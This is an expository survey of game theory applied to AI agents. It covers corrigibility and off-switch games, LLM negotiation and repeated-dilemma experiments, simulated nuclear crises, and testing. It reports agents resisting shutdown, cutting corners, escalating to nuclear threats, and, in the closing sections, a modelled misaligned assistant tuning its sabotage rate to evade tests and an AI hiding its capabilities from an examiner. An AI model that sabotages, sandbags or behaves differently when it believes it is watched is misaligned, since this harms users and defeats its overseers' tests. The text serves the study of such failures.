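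An agent can learn about its principal's goals by watching what she does instead of asking her, but her actions may not fully reveal them. Suppose she once chose the cheapest laptop, which also tied with one other for lightest, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to care about price or about weight. A buyer who cares about price would have chosen only that laptop, while one who cares about weight would have been equally likely to choose the other. Her choice then raises the probability that she cares about price from one half to only two thirds, even if she is perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there is such a limit on what the agent can learn whenever one action suits two goals.

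Asking the human is not always best, even when she makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent with code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the agent knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

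| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks and cannot say which code it has, the human should agree only if she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The agent does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. If it could tell her which code it had, always asking would give an average of 2. So an agent that acts without asking may have reasoned correctly and lacked a good way to share what it knew. The model assumes that both sides know the structure of the game, so it covers unknown payoffs but not omitted ones.

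### When the agent's idea of the payoffs is wrong

The off-switch game is a form of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and an AI system share a payoff that only the human knows. A system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argued that CIRL makes a system corrigible only if the designers have described the possible payoffs correctly.

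In his example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. The human knows which value the risky action has and can advise the system. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the system counts the −50 as +54. A system with this error takes the risky action in both cases, whatever the human advises. It therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the highest possible payoff of 2.

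Adding a shutdown command does not help if the system decides for itself whether to obey. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the human can get an average payoff of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting down any system that ignores her. The loss returns if a faulty system can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can check separately and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty.

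In their reply, *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out that every method can fail if implemented wrongly. They doubt that the inventors of CIRL ever claimed it would survive such errors, but they accept that the problem is real. An agent that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream may treat a plea for chocolate as a bias against admitting a love of vanilla.

Freedman and Gleave find further weaknesses themselves. In a game of 100 rounds, an agent that the human tells to shut down in the first round learns only that its first proposal was bad, so it prefers to wait and propose something else. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this. If asking questions lowers the payoff, the agent will also skip some of them. Freedman and Gleave do not think this is always bad, because a household robot that asks permission before it picks up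 each mug would be useless. They add that their disobedient agents mostly pause or look for more information, and rarely go ahead with what the human has just forbidden.

Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such proposals, disagree about what an agent does once it has learned all it can. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays their exchange. Yudkowsky argues that an uncertain agent could resist shutdown, go on learning about people and then act on its conclusions. If its method of interpreting people is flawed, those conclusions will be wrong, and it will no longer see a reason to defer. Russell replies that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He adds that an agent with a slightly wrong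 goal that still gave people 99.9 percent of the possible benefit would serve them far better than their own efforts. Yudkowsky answers that the agent need not be certain, because it will stop asking once it expects further evidence not to be worth the effort of gathering. He thinks that every learning rule anyone can now state would by then have led it far from what people want.

Astral Codex Ten identifies the central question as whether an agent can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. This can happen if the model omits a payoff altogether. The buyer's agent whose model omits the −20 payoff can explain a refusal only as a mistake by its principal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) similarly argues that systems that modify themselves to score well on a narrow measure may lose the concepts, such as consent or harm, that they need to understand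 a correction. This is a theoretical possibility, and it is unclear how often language models omit payoffs so completely. A shopping agent could presumably explain why people keep their addresses private, so a refusal should make sense to it even if its plan didn't account for privacy.

The harder problem is getting such an agent to ask at all. Like Carey's hard-coded command, a fixed rule to ask before giving out an address does not depend on the agent's own estimate of how useful asking would be.

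### Outcomes that nobody has ranked

Asking the principal which outcome she prefers works only if she has an answer. Standard utility theory assumes that she does. Under its completeness axiom, a person comparing any two outcomes either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called this perhaps the most questionable axiom of the theory.

Suppose the principal cannot say whether she would rather pay $380 and reveal her address or pay $420 and keep it private. If she were indifferent, a further $5 off either price would make her choose that option. If she still can't decide after the discount, she has not ranked the two options, and a single payoff number for each cannot represent her preferences. A theorist can instead give her several payoff functions, for instance one that values her privacy at $10 and another that values it at $100, and call an outcome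 better only if all of them agree. A best response is then any action that no other action beats on every function. There are usually more best responses than with a single function, so predictions of play are less precise.

An agent can harm its principal if it treats unranked outcomes as equally good. Before it has disclosed anything, it might drop the private $420 offer for the $380 offer, and then drop that for a private offer at $430. Neither switch is a clear mistake, but the principal ends up paying $10 more for what she had at the start. The agent can avoid this by never accepting an offer that is clearly worse than one it has already given up.

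Several people who share an agent may have the same problem even if each has a complete ranking. Suppose a family is choosing one laptop. The mother ranks the light one first, the fast one second and the cheap one third. The father's order is fast, cheap, light, and the daughter's is cheap, light, fast. Two of the three prefer light to fast, two prefer fast to cheap, and two prefer cheap to light, so the majority preferences form a cycle. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, any coherent ranking for a group requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue. The agent can report the disagreement to the family, who have to settle it themselves.

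### Misjudging what the other side would accept

An agent can miss a profitable deal by misjudging the market, even when its principal has given it a clear ranking of outcomes. In the laptop sale, the buyer would pay up to $500 and the seller would accept as little as $350, so a sale would create $150 of value for them to split. Both limits depend on what each side could get elsewhere. Suppose the seller's agent wrongly expects another buyer to pay $480, and the buyer's agent wrongly expects another seller to accept $400 for an identical laptop. The seller's agent will refuse any price below $480 and the buyer's agent will refuse any price above $400, so the sale fails and the two sides lose the $150.

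Neither error alone would have prevented the sale. If only the seller's agent were wrong, any price from $480 to $500 would suit both sides, and if only the buyer's agent were wrong, any price from $350 to $400 would work. The errors are $130 and $100, and the sale fails whenever they add up to more than $150. Both agents can leave the talks believing they avoided a bad bargain.

A little doubt about finding a better offer can lead the seller's agent to accept one it would otherwise refuse. If the agent gives probability *r* to finding a buyer at $480, and knows that otherwise it will have to take $350 from a dealer, then waiting is worth 350 + 130*r* dollars. It should therefore accept $400 unless *r* is above about 38 percent.

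A sale can fail without anyone making a mistake. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the buyer and seller each know only their own price limit, and the possible ranges of those limits overlap, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without outside money.

### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent that knows the other side's priorities should be able to concede terms that matter to the other side but little to itself, and get something it values in return. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether language models do this. Two agents, both running on Qwen3-235B, negotiated over a car with ten terms, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty. For each trial, the researchers gave each agent its own random weights for the terms. Some agents also received a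 ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice to demand something in return for any concession on them. Each condition had 100 trials. Scores run from 0, the worst deal an agent could accept, to 1, its ideal deal.

| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
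| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss is less than two standard errors and may be due to chance, but the results show no sign of the advantage the seller should have had. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of Qwen, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

The agents had noticed the information. Another model extracted their beliefs from their written reasoning, and by the middle of the talks, informed buyers were right about the seller's main priorities more than 70 percent of the time. This partly tested reading, since the answers were in the prompt, but agents without the list also did better than chance.

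The agents failed in the offers they made. When an agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, it usually gained nothing on its own main priorities in the same offer, and sometimes did worse on them. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as those who did not; the average difference was less than $1,000. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price depended strongly on the first price anyone named and only weakly on how much either side cared about price.

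Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down a concession and a matching demand before every offer. This did not make deals between informed agents noticeably more efficient, and the share of talks that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Both proposals were sensible on their own, but the seller's reversed the increase in the allowance that the buyer had asked for.

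The set-up may have encouraged the agents to concede. The prompts told them that making a deal was important and, late in the talks, urged them to accept anything above their limit. That limit was the value of the worst feasible contract, so they had little to gain by threatening to walk away. Both models also date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better.

Even so, the results fit poorly with the theories in this field. In a Bayesian game or a hypergame, a player's beliefs about the game, together with its payoffs, determine what it does, except when it chooses between equally good actions. Correcting a player's mistaken beliefs should therefore help it. The seller's agent had fairly accurate beliefs but did no better for having them. Similarly, the negotiators in the study of saboteurs identified the hostile player and then voted as if they had not. Even knowing everything such an agent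 believed might not be enough to predict its offers well.

The sellers may have been strategic but valued agreement more than the researchers' scores allowed. Almost any behaviour maximises some payoff, so this explanation is useful only if the same payoff also predicts what the model does when someone rewords the prompt or changes the goods. In Long and Teplica's public goods games, new wording removed most of the effects, which gives some reason to doubt that it would.

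Seeing how their deals turn out may help agents more than better descriptions of the counterparty. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), agents negotiated for six simulated countries that hid their limits and targets from one another. Agents that only reasoned step by step reached agreement 75 percent of the time, but scored 57.1 out of 100 on an index of economic health after the simulation had carried out the deals. Agents that recorded what each deal had brought and revised their approach, without retraining the underlying model, scored 68.8. Over 20 successive games their score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, compared with 65.2 for a version that carried no lessons over.

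Whether a language model counts as a strategic player seems to depend on the model, the task and what it can learn from earlier rounds. Game theory is still useful for working out what a cleverer counterparty could gain from an agent that plays badly. For example, if the first price offered largely determines the final price, a seller who has noticed this can gain by naming a high price first, even without knowing the buyer's priorities.

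## When the game ends and what decides the result

A seller who opens with a high price may make one sale but lose a customer who would have come back every year. Whether the high price is worth it depends on how likely the customer was to come back, and two agents can disagree about that even if they agree on everything about the single sale.

### How a last round undoes cooperation

Suppose a buyer's agent and a dealer's agent trade repeatedly, and either can cheat in any trade. The dealer's agent can send a worse laptop than it promised, and the buyer's agent can falsely dispute the payment. If both are honest, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with honesty as cooperation and cheating as defection.

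If both agents know that there are exactly ten trades, neither has a reason to be honest in the tenth, because the other can't punish cheating afterwards. Both can foresee this, so honesty in the ninth trade can't earn honesty in the tenth, and they should cheat in the ninth as well. The same argument applies to the eighth trade and every earlier one. Game theorists call this backward induction. If both agents follow it, each ends up with 10 points instead of 30.

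The argument assumes it is common knowledge which round is last and that both players are rational. In 1982, the economist David Kreps and colleagues showed that if each agent thinks the other may be the kind that simply responds to honesty with honesty, each can benefit from acting like that kind until close to the end.

An uncertain end can also sustain cooperation. Suppose that after every trade there is a probability *δ* of another one, and that each agent is honest until the other cheats and then cheats forever. An agent that cheats first gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later trade (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later trades is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so cheating does not pay if this is at least 1. That gives the condition

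*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Above this threshold, honesty is stable but not guaranteed, because mutual cheating is also an equilibrium. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) considers a seller who gets 3 for a good item, 4 for passing off a bad one, and nothing once the buyer stops buying. Honesty is then stable if 3/(1 − *δ*) is at least 4, so a 25 percent chance of another sale is enough.

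Now suppose the dealer's agent puts *δ* at 0.4 and the buyer's agent puts it at 0.6. Each assumes the other will be honest until betrayed. The table gives the total payoff each expects.

| | Dealer's agent (*δ* = 0.4) | Buyer's agent (*δ* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay honest | 5 | 7.5 |
| Cheat now | 5.67 | 6.5 |

The buyer's agent is honest, the dealer's agent cheats, and the first trade ends 5 to 0 in the dealer's favor. Neither agent has made a logical error, but they are reasoning about different games. If the buyer's estimate was right, the dealer's agent has also hurt its own side, which gets 6.5 on average instead of 7.5. The buyer's side gets 1.5. The buyer's agent could have protected itself by doubting that the dealer's agent shared its estimate. At *δ* = 0.6, it should start honestly only if it thinks the chance of being cheated from the start is less than half.

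An agent can misjudge how long an interaction will last. It may also be wrong about which event ends it, for instance by mistaking a promise to sell for a completed sale, or about the criterion someone will later use to decide who did well.

### Models and the chance of another round

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models respond to a game's horizon, or expected length. They used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and told the models the probability that each round would be the last. Each of the main tournaments started with 24 players: two copies each of ten fixed strategies and two language models. The table shows how often the more advanced models cooperated.

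| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 75% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 25% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The threshold of 50 percent lies between the last two rows. Gemini's cooperation collapsed between those rows, while GPT-4o mini's rose slightly. In explaining one move, GPT-4o mini correctly stated that the game had a 75 percent chance of ending, and then cooperated to build trust. Telling such a model the horizon again would therefore probably not help.

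Gemini made one of its rare cooperative moves in the shortest games because it miscalculated how long a match would last. It calculated an average of 4 rounds, when the correct figure was 1.33. An average of 4 would have been right if the chance of continuing were 75 percent, and cooperation is a sensible opening at that chance. Gemini's reasoning seems to have been good apart from the wrong match length, though this is a single move.

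*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in games that lasted ten rounds, and the models knew the length in advance. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of such games. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round, stayed above 54 percent through the ninth and never cooperated in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3 percent throughout.

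Gemini's pattern fits the argument of Kreps and colleagues. It also suggests a weakness, since a false sign that the relationship is about to end might make such an agent defect. Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, as Affonso suggests, or it may not apply backward induction. GPT-5 Nano played as backward induction prescribes, but a model that always defects, whatever the game's length, would have done the same.

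*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that all six models it tested always defected in one-off dilemmas, so repetition probably explains part of the cooperation elsewhere. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) varied how much the next round counts relative to the current one, which in theory has the same effect as varying *δ*. Most models cooperated more as this weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.99, especially those that reason before they answer.

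In *SODE* (2026), a prompt to think long-term made a reasoning model cooperate more steadily with a generous opponent. It had little effect on a model trained only to follow instructions. The prompt didn't change the rules or payoffs and gave no new facts about the game, so the reasoning model's earlier defections may have been due to poor attention to the future rather than a false belief about it.

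Researchers can also misjudge what players know about when a game ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier comparison of models' play with the theoretical prediction for players who know which round is last. Every game had 15 rounds, but the prompts gave only the current round number. The models cooperated 89 to 95 percent of the time through to the end. That would be a large departure from theory if they had known the game's length, but it can be equilibrium play for a player who expects the game to continue.

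### Misjudged working memory

An agent that works alone also has a horizon, because a language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. Developers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, or pieces of words. As a long task fills the window, the agent has to either finish or make room by summarising its work.

Fortune (2025) reports that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, observed Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarising its work and making quicker decisions as it neared what it estimated to be its context limit. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of room left. Its estimates of how many tokens remained were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety".

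As a remedy, Cognition switched on a mode with a million-token context window but stopped the model at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally. This is fairly good evidence that the apparent limit caused the shortcuts, although the mode may have changed other things too. The remedy replaces one false estimate of the remaining space with another, so the model might now start something it has no room to finish. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) lists overrunning the context window as a common failure among agents.

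Cognition has since moved to newer models. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional customer story, describes how Cognition trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night. A model that wrapped up early whenever its context window began to fill would be poorly suited to this, so the problem has probably shrunk. But long runs do not prove that the model now judges accurately how much context it has left, because better tools for storing and summarising work could also make such runs possible.

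### Which event closes the task

Suppose the seller's agent accepts $400 for the laptop. The buyer's agent may report a purchase even though nobody has paid and the seller can still choose someone else. It may also keep haggling over a price that both sides had settled.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines two errors in general terms. An agent commits a "termination miss" if it keeps reasoning or using tools after its final answer, and "premature termination" if it stops before meeting the conditions for finishing. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) classified failures in the records of agents carrying out investigations, and found a prevalence of 12.4 percent for failing to recognise that a task was complete and 6.2 percent for stopping too early. *LifelongAgentBench* describes another case, in which agents carried out several steps but never submitted an answer.

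These errors may reflect carelessness more than a wrong picture of the game. An agent can know that a sale requires payment and still lose track of whether it has paid. But they are likely to be more costly when there is a counterparty, who may treat a stray message as a binding offer. (An order to shut down also closes a task, whether or not the agent considers it finished.)

### What counts as doing well

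An agent may know exactly when a game ends and still misunderstand what decides the result. Suppose it plays ten rounds against a player that starts honestly and then copies the agent's previous move. If the agent is always honest, both finish with 30 points. If it always cheats, it finishes with 14 and the other player with 9. Honesty is the better of these plans if the agent wants as many points as possible, but cheating is better if it only wants to finish ahead. A principal who tells her agent to "win" a negotiation may get an agent that only tries to finish ahead.

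Payne and Alloui-Cros used both criteria in their tournaments. The prompt told models to maximise their total score, but each player's number of copies in the next phase depended on its points per move relative to the average. In the tournament with the shortest games, Gemini averaged 2.21 points per move and GPT-4o mini 2.17, but GPT-4o mini died out after the second of five phases, while Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places. The averages probably understate Gemini's early advantage, because it spent the later phases mostly among other defectors. Cooperating in such short games was a poor choice for GPT-4o mini by either criterion, but it was eliminated because of its relative score, not the total score it was told to maximise.

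### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

A deadline can be especially dangerous if only the final ranking counts. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The more aggressive side generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game at once. Nine games were "open-ended", though capped at 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The table gives wins and losses, excluding games between copies of the same model.

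| | Open-ended | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 changed most when the games had deadlines. Payne scored the options on a scale that the models did not see, where 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in the open-ended games to 900 in the games with deadlines. A score of 900 lies between a threat against major cities and a final warning, so the median reflects extreme threats, not necessarily extreme attacks.

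In one of these games, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Claude's forecast failed because Claude assumed GPT-5.2 would behave at the end as it had in the middle of the game. GPT-5.2 may have understood the end well. Under the prompt for one scenario, whoever held more territory at the deadline would take everything. If a narrow defeat counts the same as a total one, a losing side should prefer even a 10 percent chance of victory and a 90 percent chance of ruin to certain defeat. A player that cared how badly it lost would have a reason to refuse the gamble.

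It is hard to say how much of the change the deadlines caused, because they came with different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, and some of those scenarios directly encouraged escalation. In one, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. The models also knew that the open-ended games had a last turn. Half of the games with deadlines finished more than two turns early.

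The worst outcomes are weak evidence for a deadline effect too. Three actions ended up as all-out nuclear war, but in two of these cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme and a random accident in the simulation escalated it. GPT-5.2 made one of those choices on turn 19 of 20, where a deadline effect is plausible, but the other on turn 5 of 15. In the third case, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn. A cleaner experiment would run the same story with and without a deadline, then change the rule for deciding the winner while keeping the deadline fixed.

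### Copied habits or reasoning about the horizon

Language models are trained on many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, including the standard advice to defect in the last round. Near the end of a game, they may therefore copy how people play or what textbooks recommend without working out how the timing of the end affects their best move.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives the best evidence for this view. Models from the Qwen 2.5 family played ten rounds of a public goods game like Long and Teplica's, but in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and every token in the common pot returned 0.4 to each player. The largest instruction-tuned model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens per round when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But when Teo told it that a round was the last, it gave its usual amount at all but one randomness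 setting. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a response to the type of game, "finite" or "indefinite", and does not reason back from the end.

The model was not copying human play very closely either. In Teo's comparison data, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose on average. Affonso's results for newer models also differ from human play, since 57 percent and zero are both far from the usual human range of 10 to 20 percent. Gemini's zero could still come from textbook advice. Teo's largest model had 32 billion parameters, and he accepts that larger models may be capable of backward induction.

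Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models in their tournaments could not have recalled the right moves from memory, because the endings were random and some opponents were other language models. This argument is not quite convincing, because a model could have applied the familiar rule that cooperation works better in long games and defection in short ones at all three ending probabilities. Gemini's miscalculation is more interesting because its move matched the wrong figure, which suggests that it used the calculation. But Gemini also justified the move by citing the well-known success of the strategy that copies its opponent, so its explanation mixes calculation with recall.

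One way to separate the two is to disguise the game. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) defines two versions of a game as equivalent if they have the same actions and payoffs under different names, so a player that responds only to the payoffs should play both the same way. A disguise may fail, because a model that recognises the game can still use what it remembers about it. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models often named the original game when it was mildly disguised, but much less often when it was heavily disguised.

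*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trained models on freshly drawn payoffs because answers for new numbers are harder to recall from memory. When a model was shown solved examples without further training, its success on two-by-two games fell from 34 to 10 percent, which suggests that it was imitating the examples instead of calculating.

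To separate the effect of an uncertain ending from that of a short game, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared games that ended at random with fixed-length games of the same average duration. Their design followed an earlier experiment in which people cooperated 37.6 percent of the time when the chance of another round was 75 percent, but only 21.4 percent of the time in games of exactly four rounds. Language models also cooperated more when they might meet again, but they followed this pattern more rigidly than people did.

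A stronger test would vary some of the payoffs as well as the chance of another round. The experimenter would tell the model that it is playing against a program that cooperates until betrayed, so that each case has only one best reply. In every case, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0.

| Chance of another round | Payoff for defecting alone | Payoff if both defect | Threshold | Best reply |
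|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | Cooperate |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.67 | Defect |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | Defect |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.20 | Cooperate |

A model that has only learned to cooperate in long games and defect in short ones will get the second and fourth rows wrong. The experimenter could then repeat the test with unfamiliar wording and make the model infer which round is the last, for instance from a dealer's remark that he retires next month.

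## Mistaking a real situation for a test

The researchers who told language models that a round was the last had their own aims, but they left themselves out of the games they described. A tester is a player whose presence the tested agent may or may not suspect. A buyer's agent that finds a nearly new laptop for $350 might wonder whether the seller exists, or whether the agent's developer invented the sale to see what the agent will do. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it.

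An agent that believes it is being tested has a reason to behave well, because the tester may retrain it or refuse to release it based on what it does. But the sellers and customers in a test are usually imaginary, so the agent may also conclude that cheating them harms nobody. Tests make the agent look safer than it is if the first effect is stronger, and less safe than it is if the second is. In the second case, though, the agent may cheat a real customer too if it mistakes her for an imaginary one.

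### Testing as a game

A system can defeat a test without having a mind. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers wanted to prevent fast replication but measured it only at certain times, and the organisms evolved to replicate quickly the rest of the time. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses such cases to argue that testers should plan for an AI that behaves as if it were reasoning about the test, whatever is going on inside it.

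Testing can be modeled as a game between an evaluator and an AI that may have bad aims. The evaluator tests one copy of the AI and then decides whether to release it. If she does, a second copy acts in the real world. In a well-designed test, neither copy can tell which one it is. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, because the second copy is like a player who has forgotten whether it already took the test.

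In the main example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it to do 10,000 real tasks only if no test reveals a security hole. There is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that its goal is to plant security holes in the code it delivers after release.

A naive argument for safety assumes that a misaligned assistant sabotages a fixed share of its tasks, say 1 percent. It would then pass all the tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so an assistant that passes is almost certainly harmless. But a strategic assistant would choose its rate of sabotage with the tests in mind. Suppose that it gets 1 for each real task it sabotages and nothing for anything else, and that it cannot tell tests from real tasks. If it sabotages each task with probability *p*, its average payoff is

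(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*.

The first factor is the chance of passing, and the second is the number of security holes the assistant plants if it passes. The best choice is *p* = 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37 percent chance of passing, and if it passes, it plants about 10 security holes. A clean record lowers the probability that it is misaligned from 50 percent to 27 percent, which is still far above 1 in 23,000. The tests still help a lot, because they hold sabotage to one task in a thousand. In this model, running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 would reduce the number of security holes from about 10 to about one, but the assistant's chance of passing would still be about 37 percent.

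The result depends heavily on the assistant's payoff from honest work. If completing a real task honestly is worth even a thousandth as much to it as sabotaging one, its best plan is never to sabotage, because it would lose 10,000 small rewards by failing a test. A misaligned AI that gains something from staying in use is therefore much easier to restrain than one that cares only about sabotage.

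If the assistant can always tell tests from real tasks, it passes every test and then sabotages all 10,000 tasks. The tests can show that it is able to write secure code, but not whether it will do so on real tasks.

### Signs that give a test away

Real agents are probably somewhere in between. Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI that sometimes sees a sure sign of whether it is in a test or in real use, and otherwise learns nothing about which it is in. It matters a great deal whether the signs appear in tests or in real use.

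Suppose that one real task in a thousand contains a sign that never appears in tests, because no tester could fake it. The assistant's best plan is to sabotage only the tasks with such a sign and do the rest honestly. It plants about 10 security holes, as many as before, but is now certain to pass the tests. Adding more tests changes neither result. If one real task in ten has a sign, the assistant plants about 1,000 holes.

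Now suppose that 90 percent of tests contain a sign that they are tests, while real tasks contain no sign that they are real. The assistant behaves well whenever it recognises a test. A task without a sign is probably real, so the assistant takes more risks on these tasks and sabotages about 1 in 100 of them. Its chance of passing is again 37 percent, and it plants about 100 security holes if it passes. More realistic tests would help here, because only the tests without a sign deter the assistant from sabotage.

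All of this assumes that the company notices every security hole and treats it as proof of bad intent. But an assistant could also plant flaws that look like honest mistakes, and then a misaligned one would never be fully honest. Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating results about such simple models as results about the world.

Kovařík and colleagues also discuss two groups who think the worry is misplaced. The first expects that developers will always be able to make tests that an AI cannot distinguish from real use, or to detect scheming by looking inside the model. Kovařík and colleagues reply that looking inside a model is also a kind of test, which an AI may learn to defeat, though this is probably harder than passing a standard benchmark. The second group expects tests to become useless against a superintelligent AI, and fears that work on better tests will create a false sense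 of safety. Kovařík and colleagues reply that the evidence for this is far from conclusive. More capable AI should make it easier both to build realistic tests and to recognise them, and nobody knows which effect will be larger. There is a similar contest in computer security, where antivirus companies build decoy machines and virus writers try to recognise them.

### An AI that misreads its examiner

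An AI can also know that it is in a test and be wrong about what the test is for. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) analyses such a case with influence diagrams, which draw a game as nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what depends on what. An arrow into a decision means that the player sees the value of the node where the arrow starts before choosing. The usual version for several players, a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), assumes that everyone knows the one correct diagram. Foxabbott and colleagues instead give each player its own diagram and beliefs about which diagrams the others have in mind, what those others believe about everyone else, and so on. Beliefs about beliefs are called higher-order beliefs.

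In one example, an AI has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities with probability 0.9. It learns which it has, then shows either high or low capabilities to a human, who decides whether to release it. The AI's payoff is 1 if she releases it and −1 if she does not. The human's payoff is 0 if she does not release it. The AI is wrong about the rest of the game.

| | The real game | The game the AI believes in |
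|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | To check honesty | To check for dangerous capabilities |
| What the human sees | The AI's true level and what it shows | Only what it shows |
| Release is worth 1 to her if | the AI is honest | its true level is low |
| Release is worth −5 to her if | the AI is dishonest | its true level is high |

In the real game, the AI does best by being honest, because the human releases any AI that shows its true level. In the game the AI believes it is playing, the human wants a weak AI and has to rely on what it shows her, so it should always show low capabilities. The AI is certain that this is the game and that the human believes so too. When its capabilities are high, it therefore hides them, but the human sees this and does not release it. The AI expected a payoff of 1 whatever its level, but it gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. The human gets 0.9 instead of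 1. The AI would not have attempted the deception if it had known what the human could see.

Harsanyi's method does not apply here because it requires both players' beliefs to follow from a single distribution. The AI assigns probability zero to the real game, so a shared distribution would have to do the same. But the human is certain of the real game, which she could not be under that distribution.

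Nash equilibrium also gives poor guidance. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for the whole collection of diagrams if everything is finite and players remember their earlier moves. But the human is certain that the AI's imagined game is not the real one, so she expects her choices in that game to have no effect on her payoff. An equilibrium can therefore have her choosing at random there. The AI believes the imagined game is real and has no reason to expect random behaviour from a sensible examiner.

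Foxabbott and colleagues propose starting from the deepest belief and working outwards. Suppose the AI thinks the human expects it to show its true level.

1. In the AI's picture, the human's best response is to release it only if it shows low capabilities.
2. The AI's best response to that is always to show low capabilities.
3. The human knows how the AI is reasoning, and her best response in the real game is to release it only if what it shows is true.

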